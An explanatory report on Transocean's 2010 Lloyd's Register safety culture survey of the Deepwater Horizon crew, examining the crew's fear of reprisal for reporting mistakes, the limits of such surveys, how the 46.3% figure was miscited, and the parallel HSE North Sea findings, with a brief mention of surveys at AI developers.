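# Transocean's 2010 safety culture survey, crews' fear of reporting, and employee surveys at AI developers

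## The Deepwater Horizon, its owner, and what safety culture surveys measure

The Deepwater Horizon was an offshore drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. About five weeks earlier, its owner, the drilling contractor Transocean, had brought in reviewers from Lloyd's Register, a British firm that inspects and certifies ships and industrial plant, to question the crew about safety. About 54% of the rig's workers expressed fear of reprisals for reporting problems, according to the trade news site Energy Voice, but the review also called the rig "relatively strong". Other hazardous industries run similar surveys, and the same problem could arise at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If their employees were afraid to report a mistake, a survey might not detect that fear, depending on what it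 measures, and the results might not reach anyone able to act on them.

### The accident

BP held 65% of the lease on the Macondo well, about 40 miles off Louisiana, and as operator it designed the well and supervised the work. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon and employed 79 of the 126 people aboard. Halliburton, an oil field services company, designed and pumped the cement that had to keep oil and gas out of the well. On April 20 the crew was preparing to plug the well and leave it for later production. They ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether anything leaks in. Pressure built up, which meant the test had failed, but the team took it as a pass. They then began replacing the drilling mud, whose weight holds oil and gas down, with lighter seawater. Gas came up the well and exploded on the rig that evening, and the blowout preventer, a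 stack of valves on the seabed, did not seal the well. Eleven people died and 17 were injured. The rig sank two days later, and oil ran into the Gulf for 87 days.

In *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), a National Academies committee listed a dozen flawed decisions and actions behind the disaster. The operator, the drilling contractor and the service companies all contributed to them, and the committee took them as evidence of a weak safety culture.

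### Personal safety and process safety

Executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig on the day of the blowout, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury, one that keeps a worker from normal duties.

That record concerned personal safety, which means preventing injuries to individual workers, such as those from falls and dropped objects. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents such as blowouts, fires and explosions. Gloves, harnesses and tidy decks reduce injuries to workers, but controlling a well requires sound cement, mud of the right weight, a working blowout preventer, and a crew that notices a kick (an unwanted flow of fluid or gas into the well) early enough to stop it.

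Companies usually measure personal safety by the total recordable incident rate. They add up deaths and injuries that led to missed work, lighter duties or treatment beyond first aid, multiply the sum by 200,000 and divide by the hours worked. A death and a cut that needs stitches each count as one. A misread pressure test or a kick that the crew catches late affects the rate only if someone gets hurt, so a rig can lose several of its defenses against a blowout while its injury rate keeps falling.

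A long run of good years is also less reassuring than it looks. If one rig had a 1 in 500 chance of a blowout each year and another, badly run, had a 1 in 50 chance, the first would get through seven years without a blowout about 99% of the time and the second about 87% of the time. Seven years without a blowout would therefore be little help in telling which rig was badly run.

*Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes several sites that had low injury rates before a disaster. A Phillips chemical plant had run for several million working hours without a lost-time injury before explosions killed 23 workers there in 1989. The Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award for its low injury rate a few weeks before a heat exchanger nearly 40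 years old burst in 2010 and killed seven. These cases show that a low injury rate does not rule out a disaster. Because the board drew them from sites that had disasters, they don't show how many sites with equally low injury rates never had one.

Companies and regulators therefore want leading indicators, measures meant to show rising risk before an accident. One is the time a crew takes to respond to a kick. A safety culture survey may be another. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* cites offshore studies that link better staff attitudes to fewer oil and gas leaks.

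### Safety culture and safety climate

Safety culture means the shared values and assumptions that shape how people in an organization treat risk. Safety climate is a narrower term for what employees say about safety when asked at a given time. The National Safety Council, a US nonprofit, observes in a literature review that writers often use the two terms interchangeably, and most studies that claim to deal with culture have dealt with climate. Climate is also less stable than culture, since the same crew may answer differently when the job is running late.

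Much of the safety literature takes its model of culture from the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, who divided culture into three levels. Artifacts are what a visitor can see or read. Espoused values are what people tell the visitor they believe. Basic assumptions are beliefs people have held so long that they no longer notice them.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board depicts Schein's levels as an iceberg. The part above the waterline contains a company's proclaimed values, messages, policies and visible practices. The part below contains norms, attitudes, basic assumptions and the values people act on. A mismatch between the two parts is the most telling evidence for an assessor. For example, a company may give every worker the authority to stop a dangerous job, while everyone on the crew remembers somebody who used it and lost a posting.

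A questionnaire collects statements, so it mostly measures what lies above the waterline in the board's drawing. It can record that 90% of a crew agree that managers put safety first. The deeper levels are much harder to measure, because people cannot report an assumption they have stopped noticing. A crew that takes injury-free days as proof of safety will sincerely agree that the rig is safe. People also keep some of what they do notice to themselves. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance* says that respondents "may or may not be able (or willing)" to report on the deeper levels. Questionnaires do ask about attitudes, which the drawing places below the waterline, but they capture only what people are willing to put on a form.

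Some researchers think the evidence does not support Schein's layers at all. Even if they are right, the practical difficulty remains, because there is still a gap between what people say and what they do. An assessment that BP commissioned after the blowout illustrates the difficulty. The assessor credited BP with "a well elaborated safety culture", citing its programs, policies and procedures among other evidence. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that the assessment had not examined whether BP followed its own risk policies at Macondo.

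Workers' answers to climate surveys still give some information about the values a company acts on, because, as the National Academies point out, workers judge how much safety matters largely by watching what managers do when it conflicts with production.

### Questionnaires, interviews and focus groups

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to hear from a whole workforce. Everyone gets the same questions, people can answer anonymously, and the results can be compared numerically between departments, ranks and years. Comparing ranks is especially useful because senior executives consistently rate their organization's safety culture higher than middle managers and front-line workers do.

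Survey numbers also tend to look more exact than they are. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns nuclear operators about this in *Performing safety culture self-assessments* (2016), and adds that a questionnaire may pick up symptoms but miss their causes. If 30% of a crew say they fear punishment, the survey does not show whom they fear or what happened to the last person who reported something. Managers may also decide that the scores are good enough and not investigate further.

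An interviewer can ask workers what they have seen happen to colleagues, which can help explain a fear of reporting as well as record it. After the accident, one Transocean worker told U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigators of seeing people fired because somebody had written a bad START card about them. START (See, Think, Act, Reinforce, Track) was Transocean's system of observation cards for hazards. A survey that asked only how strongly workers agreed with a statement would not have produced that detail. But interviewees are not anonymous to the interviewer, and they may suspect the interviewer of working for management. Interviews also take a long time to analyze, and it can be hard to tell whether a vivid story describes one incident or a common practice.

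In a focus group, a facilitator asks several employees to discuss a topic together. The IAEA values the method because it exposes power relations. An observer can see who speaks first and who goes quiet when a supervisor joins in. For the same reason, a focus group is probably the worst of the three settings for admitting fear. Where trust is low, the National Academies suggest limiting each group to a single rank, or even a single department.

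The National Academies recommend using several methods because each one misses some things. Assessors commonly run a questionnaire first to see which departments or topics score badly, then hold focus groups to find out what the scores mean. The IAEA advises assessors to compare the themes from each method and not to turn what people said in interviews into percentages.

### Asking about fear of reprisal

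Fear of reprisal is an employee's belief that reporting a mistake or raising a concern will bring punishment, such as dismissal. Survey writers usually measure it by asking employees whether they agree that they can speak up without such fear. The National Academies describe a workplace where staff raise safety concerns "without fear of retaliation, intimidation, harassment, or discrimination". A survey writer might turn that description into the item "I can report a mistake I have made without fear of reprisal", with five possible answers scored from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

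Suppose that, of 100 people who answer, 15 strongly agree, 30 agree, 25 choose the midpoint, 20 disagree and 10 strongly disagree. The company could truthfully announce that 45% can report a mistake without fear, that 30% cannot, or that the average score was 3.2, slightly above the middle of the scale. Each figure gives a different impression of the same workplace. The 25 people in the middle deserve more attention than they tend to get, because someone who is unsure whether reporting is safe may well not report.

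Small changes in wording also affect the results. A worker may feel free to point out a corroded valve but still hide their own mistakes, so an item about "raising safety concerns" can score well where an item about one's own mistakes scores badly. Asking what "people here" fear exposes the respondent less than asking what "I" fear, but it partly measures rumor. Some questionnaires include reversed items, such as "People who report mistakes here get into trouble". A high score on these items indicates a problem, so on a 1-to-5 scale the analyst subtracts each answer from 6 before averaging it with the rest.

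Employees who fear reprisal also have a reason not to say so on their employer's survey, since admitting that fear is itself a kind of report. Social desirability bias, the general tendency to give answers that look good, can also lead them to understate it. A team reporting to the National Academies has worked with offshore experts on measures meant to be less prone to that bias. With an ordinary questionnaire, it seems safer to treat the measured level of fear as a minimum.

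### Who answers, and whose answers appear

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. If all 120 people aboard a rig are invited and 84 return the form, the rate is 70%. The IAEA warns that rates below about that level can compromise a questionnaire's validity. The rate also depends on who counts as invited. Offshore crews work in rotation, and if another 120 people on the rig's roster were ashore that week, the same 84 forms cover only 35% of the workforce.

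A survey with a respectable response rate can still have non-response bias, the error that arises when people who do not answer differ from those who do. Suppose that 48 of the 120 people aboard, or 40%, fear reprisal. Half of them throw the form away and the other 24 answer. Of the 72 who are not afraid, 60 answer. That again makes 84 forms and a response rate of 70%, but only 24 of the 84, or 29%, report fear, even though everyone who answers is honest. An analyst who had just the forms could conclude only that the true figure was between 20%, if none of the 36 people who did not answer were afraid, and 50%, if all of them were.

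People are more likely to answer a survey, and to answer candidly, if they believe nobody can trace their answers to them. Many doubt this, and in a small organization they may be right. Surveys therefore report separate results only for groups with a minimum number of respondents, often five or ten. This protection is imperfect, because if all ten members of a group give the same answer, their manager knows what each of them said. The minimum can also hide fear in a small group. Suppose the six subsea engineers on a rig, who look after the blowout preventer, all say they fear reprisal, but the survey reports no group smaller than ten. The analyst combines their answers with those of the rest of the 60-person maintenance department, where nobody else is afraid, and the department's published figure is 10%.

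## How Lloyd's Register surveyed Transocean's crews and what it found

### When Transocean ordered the review

Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice that Transocean commissioned the culture review in November 2009. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites an internal Transocean notice of October 21, 2009, that announced an evaluation of safety processes and culture. Both dates can be right if Transocean told its staff about the plan in October and engaged Lloyd's Register a few weeks later. Energy Voice, following the New York Times, also reported that Transocean ordered the review just a month before the blowout, and the U.S. Coast Guard (2011) wrote in its report on the accident that Transocean hired Lloyd's Register in March 2010. Both later dates seem to mark the start of the fieldwork, not the order.

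The evaluation came after four workers died in separate incidents in 2009. Transocean's chief executive, Steven Newman, said the company temporarily halted its entire fleet in response, according to the Jackson Free Press. None of the four can have died on the Deepwater Horizon, which was partway through seven years without a lost-time injury. The deaths and their earlier date suggest that Transocean was worried about its fleet, and that the Deepwater Horizon was one of the places the reviewers visited rather than the reason for the review, even though they were called in only a month before the blowout.

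Lloyd's Register did its fieldwork between March 9 and March 26, 2010, and its reviewers were on the Deepwater Horizon from March 12 to 16. The crew had dealt with a kick in the Macondo well on March 8, and the blowout came five weeks after the reviewers left. The summary report for Transocean's North America division is dated July 2, 2010, ten weeks after the blowout. Lloyd's Register therefore either wrote the summary's favorable verdict on the rig or left it unchanged after learning what had happened there.

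### How the reviewers worked

The Coast Guard lists the document as a review of the climate and culture of Transocean's safety management system. Such a system is the set of written procedures a drilling or shipping company uses to assign responsibility, plan dangerous jobs and follow up incidents. The reviewers therefore looked at Transocean's manuals as well as its employees' attitudes, and some of their findings are more about paperwork than fear of reporting.

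Lloyd's Register's reviewers visited the Deepwater Horizon, three other Transocean rigs (the Development Driller II, the Marianas and the Discoverer Clear Leader) and the company's Houston offices. They surveyed and interviewed hundreds of employees at these sites, according to *Lessons Learned*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011). On the Deepwater Horizon, two reviewers held focus groups and one-on-one interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, the New York Times reported. Participants also answered a questionnaire, which Lloyd's Register called a perception survey. Combining these methods, as the National Academies recommend, let the reviewers compare what people said in person with how the same workforce answered the questionnaire.

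The review covered Transocean's crew but not the people aboard who worked for BP, Halliburton and other companies. Some of the decisions that led to the blowout involved more than one company, as when Transocean's drillers and BP's representatives on the rig discussed the negative pressure test. A Transocean worker may have been willing to report a mistake to a Transocean supervisor but reluctant to contradict BP, the customer, and questions about reprisals at Transocean would not reveal that reluctance.

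A five-day visit also reaches mainly the people on board, so the reviewers will have missed many of the rig's regular workers, who were at home that week. Some of those who answered in March were therefore probably ashore on April 20, and some of those aboard that evening had never met the reviewers.

### The separate assessment of the equipment

News reports in the summer of 2010 often conflated the culture review with an assessment of the rig's equipment. Transocean had also commissioned that assessment, in March 2010, from ModuSpec USA, an inspection company in the Lloyd's Register group. The March commission may be one source of the confusion over dates. According to the Coast Guard, ModuSpec worked on the rig from April 1 to 14, finishing six days before the blowout.

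ModuSpec's inspectors looked at machinery and structure. They found corroded saltwater and freshwater pipes with damaged or inoperable valves, two hydraulic watertight doors that did not work, and escape routes in the rig's columns that needed repair or replacement. Smaller defects included a faulty general alarm light and damage to two lifeboats. The Coast Guard judged that it would have ordered the rig to stop operating if it had known about the pipes and doors. Energy Voice reported at least 36 pieces of equipment in poor repair, whose failure "may lead to loss of life, serious injury or environmental damage". It credited this finding to Lloyd's Register's team along with the culture findings, but a list of defective equipment almost certainly comes from ModuSpec.

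Workers had told the culture reviewers that Transocean was systematically deferring maintenance to save money. On its own, that is an opinion that maintenance crews in many industries would share. ModuSpec's list gives it some independent support, because inspectors examining pipes and doors found the sort of neglect that workers had described two or three weeks earlier. The list does not establish why the repairs were late, since a valve could stay corroded because a spare part was on order or because a manager was protecting a budget.

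### Trust on the rig and distance from Houston

The reviewers found a strong team culture and mutual trust between crews on the Deepwater Horizon, and called the rig's safety culture robust, largely fair and inclusive. They thought it was contributing to a "just culture", safety specialists' term for a workplace that does not punish people for honest mistakes. Almost everyone felt able to raise a safety concern and expected the rig's managers to act on it if it was within their control. Several participants praised their supervisors for backing them, and the reviewers wrote that a worker with a justified concern could count on rig management's full support.

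The reviewers' best-known conclusion was that the Deepwater Horizon was "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Newspapers usually shortened this to "relatively strong", which makes the conclusion sound broader than it was. It covered many core aspects, presumably not all, and safety management includes procedures and supervision as well as willingness to report. "Relatively" also implies a comparison. If the reviewers were comparing the rig with the other three they visited, they were ranking it within a company that had just had four deaths.

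Directly after their praise, the reviewers noted a limit to this trust. Workers felt they could influence problems the rig could solve itself but had little say at divisional or corporate level. A crew can fix a loose handrail, but it cannot decide to take the rig out of service for major repairs, hire more people or rewrite the company's manual, and several complaints in the review were about decisions like these. Six of about forty participants, 15% by the count in *Lessons Learned*, said there were not always enough people to do the work safely. Reuters, citing the summary, reported that a third of the workers on the rig thought Transocean's 2007 merger with its rival GlobalSantaFe had made safety worse. Workers also said they often saw unsafe behavior on the rig.

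According to the New York Times, the reviewers traced the crews' fear of reprisal to decisions made at head office in Houston more than to anything the rig's own leaders did. That would explain how a worker could think well of a supervisor and still hide a mistake from him. The supervisor might respond decently, but once he passes the report up to his managers, people who have never met the worker decide what happens next.

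Workers' written comments on the survey forms suggest what they expected. One was "petrified of dropping anything from heights". This worker was afraid only of getting fired, not of hurting anybody, because barriers kept everyone out of the area below. Another wrote that the company was "always using fear tactics". Two comments cannot show how common such feelings were, and newspapers tend to pick the most striking ones. But "reprisal" could mean anything from an awkward conversation to dismissal, and the comments show that at least one worker feared dismissal.

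### Investigations and START cards

Two parts of Transocean's safety system depended on workers volunteering information, and the reviewers found trouble with both.

One was the investigation of incidents, which nearly 40% of participants across the whole review believed the company used to apportion blame. The reviewers also found that 43.6% of those who answered the questionnaire worked with a fear of reprisal if an incident or "near hit" occurred. A near hit, usually called a near miss, is an event that could have hurt someone but did not. The reviewers wrote that this fear was strongly related to the investigation process. A worker who reports a near hit starts an investigation, and if the investigators are looking for somebody to blame, that worker's name is the first they have. Since nobody got hurt, the worker could have avoided the investigation by keeping quiet.

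The other was START, Transocean's system of observation cards. The New York Times reported that nearly everyone the reviewers interviewed on the Deepwater Horizon thought START was counterproductive, and that workers were entering false data to get around it. The reviewers concluded that the false data distorted the company's picture of safety on the rig.

People who are afraid of the reporting system but have to use it might invent harmless cards. If supervisors expect everyone to hand in cards regularly, a made-up card about reminding a colleague to wear gloves satisfies them and harms no one. A truthful card about a serious mistake can get a colleague fired, as the worker who spoke to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had seen.

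Invented cards mislead anyone ashore who relies on them more than if the crew had stopped writing cards. Suppose a crew sends in 500 cards a month and the number falls to 100. A manager in Houston would probably notice and ask why. If the crew keeps sending 500 but invents 400 of them, about gloves and handrails, the manager sees a crew that reports diligently and a rig with only minor problems. A company that treats the number of cards as a leading indicator would then take cards the crew invented out of fear as a sign that the rig was doing well.

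Workers evidently told the reviewers about the false entries. Admitting to these is riskier than complaining that a form is a waste of time, so workers cannot have been entirely guarded in the interviews and focus groups.

### What crews did not know

Some of the reviewers' most serious findings concerned inexperience rather than fear. They concluded that many crew members and front-line supervisors had been promoted too readily, without enough time on the job to appreciate the hazards, Energy Voice reported. *Lessons Learned* quotes the reviewers as saying that crews "don't always know what they don't know". The reviewers thought it highly likely that front-line crews believed they knew every hazard when they did not.

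Crews told the reviewers that Transocean's manual was "unstructured", "hard to navigate" and "not written with the end user in mind". It also distinguished poorly between what Transocean required and how crews should do it. A driller with 20 years' experience can work out which sentence in a long procedure matters, but someone promoted last year may need the manual to make that clear. The reviewers also described problems with how Transocean managed and communicated changes, and with its several risk management policies, which were complicated and which crews applied inconsistently.

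This part of the review limits what one can conclude from the rest of it. When the overwhelming majority of a crew say they feel empowered on safety, they can only be referring to hazards they have noticed. A worker who does not recognize a dangerous pressure reading will not report it, however approachable the supervisor is, and will still sincerely say that they can raise concerns. More training might even lower such a crew's score for a while, as people realize how many hazards they had missed.

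Participants also thought that THINK, Transocean's procedure for planning a job and its hazards, was sound and contributed to safe work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later concluded that Transocean had not properly carried out its planning and risk management at Macondo. Participants described the lost-time incident rate as a key driver of awareness and safe behavior. The crew felt good about safety on the rig largely because few people had been hurt there, but they could learn very little about the well from that record.

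### What the 46.3% counts

The review's best-known result, from a single question, is that only 46.3% of participants felt that, if their own actions led to a potentially risky situation, "they could report it without any fear of reprisal". Chernoff (2010) quoted this result from the reviewers' executive summary in *Study*, a story for CNN. The summary's examples of such actions were forgetting to do something, damaging equipment, and dropping an object from height.

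Two features of the wording make it hard to answer yes. The question was about the respondent's own mistakes, not hazards in general. And if the questionnaire used the phrase "any fear", as the summary did, a worker with slight misgivings should have answered no, just like a worker who was certain of dismissal. The figure measures how many people felt entirely safe, but not how frightened the others were.

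At least four versions of the review's findings on fear have since gone into circulation, and they do not all describe the same thing.

| Figure | Whom it describes | What it is said to count | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.3% | Participants on the Deepwater Horizon | Those who could report their own risky action without any fear | Chernoff |
| About 54% | Workers on the Deepwater Horizon | Those who expressed fear of reprisals for reporting problems | Energy Voice, from the New York Times |
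| 46% | Crew members on the Deepwater Horizon | Those who felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals | *Lessons Learned* |
| 43.6% | Participants in the whole review | Those who worked with a fear of reprisal after an incident or near hit | U.S. Coast Guard |

The 54% almost certainly comes from subtracting 46.3% from 100%. The arithmetic is right, but the description overstates the answers, because people who did not agree that they could report without fear may include some who were unsure, if the form offered a midpoint, as well as those who were afraid. For example, if 19 of 41 people agreed, eight chose the midpoint and 14 disagreed, then 54% would not have agreed, but only 34% would have said they were afraid. The safest wording is Reuters's, that fewer than half felt they could report such an action without reprisal.

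The 46% in *Lessons Learned* appears to reverse the survey result. The commission wrote that some 46% of crew members felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals, whereas in the summary 46.3% is the share who were not afraid. The commission may have been reporting a different question, about colleagues instead of oneself. But if 41 people answered both questions, exactly 19 would have had to say yes to each, and it seems likelier that somebody reversed the result while shortening it. The share of people who were afraid across the whole review, 43.6%, may have made this mistake easier because it has the same three digits as 46.3%.

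Because the answers divided almost evenly, the inversion only changes the number of people without confidence in reporting from 22 to 19, out of 41. If only 15% had felt able to report, the same mistake would have made a very frightened crew look fairly confident. The commission's sentence also replaced respondents' own fear with that of their colleagues, which is probably more misleading, since answers about colleagues partly reflect rumor.

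### How many people answered

The number of respondents can be estimated from the percentage. The smallest group that can produce a share rounding to 46.3% is 41 people, with 19 of them making up the share. The next possible sizes are 54, with 25 people, and 67, with 31. Since the New York Times counted at least 40 workers in the interviews and focus groups, 41 is by far the best guess, although more people could have filled in the questionnaire.

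Forty-one people, 19 of whom said they could report their own mistake without fear, are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample from a much larger workforce, the 95% confidence interval for the share who felt able to report would run from about 32% to 61%, so the survey cannot show whether most of the crew lacked that confidence or only a large minority did. Even at 61%, nearly two workers in five would not say that they could report their own mistake without fear.

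The sample included much of the crew, which narrows the range. If the reviewers drew 41 people at random from 79 Transocean workers, the number aboard on the day of the accident, the interval shrinks to about 36% to 57%. But the selection may not have been random. Supervisors may have sent people they could spare, and the most suspicious workers may have avoided taking part. Without any assumption about the 38 who did not take part, the share of the 79 who would have said yes could be anywhere from 24% to 72%.

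The small sample also makes it hard to tell whether fear was more common on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig with the good verdict, than on the other rigs. Energy Voice put the share who expressed fear at 43% on the four rigs together and about 54% on the Deepwater Horizon. Suppose that 200 people answered across the four rigs. Then 87 of them were afraid, 22 on the Deepwater Horizon and 65 of the 159 on the other rigs, or 41%. The gap between the Deepwater Horizon and the other rigs would be 13 points, with a 95% interval from -4 to 30 points, so chance could easily account for it. The two figures may not come from the same question either, because the Coast Guard's version of the 43.6% is about incidents and near hits in general, while the 46.3% is about the respondent's own actions.

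The comparison shows that crews on more than one rig feared reprisals. It does not support the idea that the Deepwater Horizon was relatively strong in this respect, and the rig earned its good verdict for something other than its crew's answers about reprisals.

### Could dropped objects explain the result?

According to Reuters, the reviewers wrote in the summary that the 46.3% result seemed to contradict their appraisal of trust on the rig. They thought a significant proportion of the fear was likely to concern dropped objects, both actual incidents and near hits. If so, the result would be consistent with their findings.

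This has some merit. Workers had told the surveyors that they feared reprisal specifically for reporting dropped objects, and the worwho wrote of being afraid of getting fired was also referring to dropped objects. Offshore companies have good reason to be strict about these, because a wrench that falls from a derrick can kill a person on the deck below. The survey also put forgotten tasks, damaged equipment and dropped objects into one question with one answer. A worker who would freely report the first two but not the third could not honestly claim to be free of fear, so anxiety about dropped objects alone could have lowered the score for all three.

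But "a significant proportion" is vague, and its size matters a good deal. If 22 of the 41 did not affirm that they could report, and half of those were thinking only of dropped objects, then 11 people, or 27% of the participants, still lacked confidence about reporting other mistakes. For that share to fall to around 10%, about four in five of the 22 would have to have been thinking only of dropped objects. The question itself gives no way to tell how many were.

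The reviewers' findings across the four rigs also suggest that the fear extended beyond dropped objects. The reviewers tied fear of reprisal to the way Transocean investigated incidents, and those investigations covered far more than dropped objects. Someone who had seen a coworker dismissed after an investigation into a dropped tool would have little reason to expect better treatment for damaging a pump or forgetting to open a valve. The fear could have started with dropped objects and then spread.

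Even if the fear had stayed confined to dropped objects, the company would still have been failing to hear about a hazard that kills people, and about near hits that might help prevent the next death. The explanation makes the result less alarming for process safety, since a dropped tool usually endangers individual workers and not the well. But the rig would still not have been a place where people could safely admit mistakes, as the reviewers' phrase "just culture" implies it was.

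The contradiction that troubled the reviewers may not be real. Their favorable evidence was mostly about raising concerns with supervisors on the rig, while the 46.3% figure was about reporting one's own mistakes to a company that acted from Houston. A person can easily be confident about the first and afraid of the second. If "almost everyone" who felt able to raise concerns meant 37 of the 41, for example, and only 19 felt able to report their own mistakes, then at least 18 people felt able to do the first but not the second. This would also fit the workers' sense that they had little influence beyond the rig.

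The interviews may also have given too favorable a picture, since workers were not anonymous in them. Workers criticized START frankly, which suggests that they were not simply telling the reviewers what management wanted to hear. But complaints about START were widespread, and workers could make them without admitting to anything themselves, as they would have to do if they said they would hide a mistake. When the two methods disagreed on that point, the reviewers looked for a reason to discount the questionnaire, though they had at least as much reason to doubt the interviews.

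Comparing departments would have tested the dropped-objects explanation fairly well, because drill-floor and deck crews handle heavy things at height all day, while cooks, engine room staff and the people who keep the rig in position seldom do. Suppose 20 of the 41 participants worked on the drill floor or deck and 21 worked elsewhere. If dropped objects accounted for most of the fear, perhaps 18 of the 22 people without confidence in reporting would come from the first group and four from the second. If the fear were general, about 11 would come from each. A difference that large would show up even in a sample this small. Asking three separate questions instead of the combined one would have been simpler still.

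## What Transocean already knew, and who read the review

When reviewers from Lloyd's Register boarded the Deepwater Horizon in March 2010, Transocean already had a report describing similar fear among its North Sea crews. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had inspected four Transocean rigs there in 2009 and sent the company its findings in February 2010.

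### HSE's inspection in the North Sea

Specialists in offshore drilling visited the four rigs and interviewed about 150 workers and managers, according to TIME (2010). HSE did not publish the specialists' report, so the public knows it through journalists' quotations. TIME quoted from a six-page executive summary.

The inspectors wrote that the most prominent and consistent feature of Transocean's culture was "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". Workers expected to be punished if they had an accident. The trade magazine SHP reported that some were avoiding risky jobs because they thought a mistake would get them fired. The inspectors also concluded that how workers expected managers to respond affected how much they reported, "such that some events go unreported".

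HSE's inspectors believed that workers were keeping incidents to themselves, which goes further than Lloyd's Register's figures. A questionnaire can establish that people feel unable to report a mistake, but some of them may report it anyway. Neither TIME nor SHP gives the number of unreported incidents, which would be hard to determine because an inspector learns of one only when somebody admits to it.

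Workers on more than one rig also accused offshore managers of "bullying, aggression, harassment, humiliation and intimidation". Those affected felt unable to complain because they feared managers would blame them. Jake Molloy, an organizer for the RMT, a union that represents British offshore workers, told TIME that the worst effect of dismissals was to make the remaining workers less likely to report accidents or stop a job. Molloy had an interest in putting this strongly, but three Transocean workers had recently settled wrongful dismissal suits out of court.

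HSE linked the blame to how Transocean explained accidents. The company's safety policy stressed personal responsibility and accountability, whereas HSE held that incidents tend to result from failures of management control. *Spotlight on safety* (White, 2010) quoted the inspectors' judgment that Transocean "has not considered the human contribution to safety in a structured and systematic manner". The neglected factors included fatigue, distraction and poor communication. A company that looks only at personal responsibility will discipline a worker who drops a wrench at the end of a long shift, without changing the shift pattern.

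The inspectors also credited Transocean with emphasizing training, supporting several safety initiatives and keeping its staff well informed about incidents. They considered its senior managers committed to health and safety, and noted that many workers had stayed with the company for years. These strengths are compatible with the finding on blame, since a company can circulate careful accounts of the incidents it knows about while its workers hide others.

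Several of HSE's findings match what Lloyd's Register found in the Gulf of Mexico. Safety manuals on the North Sea rigs were scarce and out of date, and crews in the Gulf found theirs hard to use. North Sea workers saw senior managers mainly on what the inspectors called "VIP trips with superficial tours of the rig", and the Deepwater Horizon's crew felt they had little influence on the company ashore. HSE's findings covered four of the 18 rigs that Transocean kept in the North Sea, and the press accounts do not explain how HSE chose them. Still, a regulator and a firm hired by Transocean found fear of punishment on opposite sides of the Atlantic within a year of each other, which makes it harder to attribute the Deepwater Horizon result to one crew's worries about dropped objects.

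It is less clear who at Transocean read HSE's report that spring. The company's British managing director and a spokesman in Houston both responded to it in September, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone passed it to the North America division before the blowout. Transocean had ordered the Lloyd's Register review before HSE's report arrived, so the report did not prompt that review.

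### Transocean's reply and the industry's survey

The report became public after someone leaked it to the RMT, and the Guardian wrote about it on September 6, 2010. The next day a House of Commons committee began questioning the industry about whether a disaster like Macondo could happen in British waters.

Transocean said that HSE had confirmed its commitment to "an organisational culture based on trust and respect". The same statement named HSE and Lloyd's Register as outside assessors who had helped the company improve. Inspectors who believed that senior managers had good intentions may well have written something that supports the claim of commitment. But their main finding was about how the company treated people on the rigs.

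Paul King, the British managing director, told the Members of Parliament (MPs) that the findings rested on "isolated cases", Energy Voice reported. He said an exercise involving 500 of the company's 1,200 staff had produced no evidence of widespread intimidation. That exercise reached more than three times as many people as HSE's interviews, but it was apparently the company's own, which gave frightened workers a reason to hold back. The two results may not conflict, because bullying on two rigs out of four would be "more than one rig" without being widespread. King's answer also dealt mostly with bullying and did little to address the finding about discipline and blame, which the inspectors had called the most consistent one.

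The MPs asked King about a practice known as "Not Required Back", in which a rig's owner tells a contractor that it no longer wants a particular worker aboard. The worker loses the posting without being formally dismissed. The trade body Oil & Gas UK had issued guidelines in 2009 against doing this without justification. According to SHP, King replied that managers would talk to such a worker offshore and explain why they would not be coming back. The reply did not deny that these removals happened.

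Malcolm Webb, the chief executive of Oil & Gas UK, gave the committee more reassuring evidence from a survey of offshore workers, part of an HSE program on the condition of aging platforms. The survey gave "very high assurance" that workers felt free to intervene on safety "without fear of retribution". This appears to contradict what HSE's inspectors had heard on Transocean's rigs, but the survey covered the whole industry, and an industry average can hide a problem at one company. Suppose Transocean employs 5% of offshore workers. If half of its workers feared retribution and nobody else did, 97.5% of the industry would still say they could intervene freely.

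As Webb described it, the survey was also about intervening, not admitting one's own mistakes. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had given very different answers about the two.

SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reported HSE's finding that companies generally did not measure whether workers' involvement, or the work of elected safety representatives, led to improvements. Even where workers were free to speak, companies might therefore not know whether it made a difference.

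In *UK Deepwater Drilling* (2011), MPs on the Energy and Climate Change Committee noted that HSE's accounts of bullying contradicted the industry's assurances that it would hear and protect whistleblowers, according to WiredGov's *MPs publish report on UK deepwater drilling* (2011). They worried that commercial pressure to keep a rig drilling could intimidate people who raised safety problems. The committee's chair, Tim Yeo, said rig operators must make it easier for staff to raise concerns without fear, which suggests the survey had not persuaded the committee.

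### Who saw Lloyd's Register's results

The reviewers finished their fieldwork 25 days before the blowout. Consultants often share first impressions with a client before leaving a site, but the published accounts do not mention Lloyd's Register doing so with the rig's managers or with Houston. The only results document with a known date is the North America summary of July 2. Transocean may have seen a draft or a report on a single rig earlier, but the public record does not show that anyone at the company had the findings by April 20. The executives who flew out that day to congratulate the crew on its injury record may not have known what the review had found.

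There is also no sign that BP received the review before newspapers wrote about it. Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice that its reports were confidential, so BP would presumably have needed Transocean to share them. BP's own auditors had found 390 overdue maintenance jobs on the rig in September 2009, amounting to 3,545 hours of work, and many of their recommendations were still open when they checked again on March 29, 2010. The review recorded the workers' explanation, which was that Transocean wanted to save money. Together, the audit and the review would have made a stronger case for intervening than either did alone.

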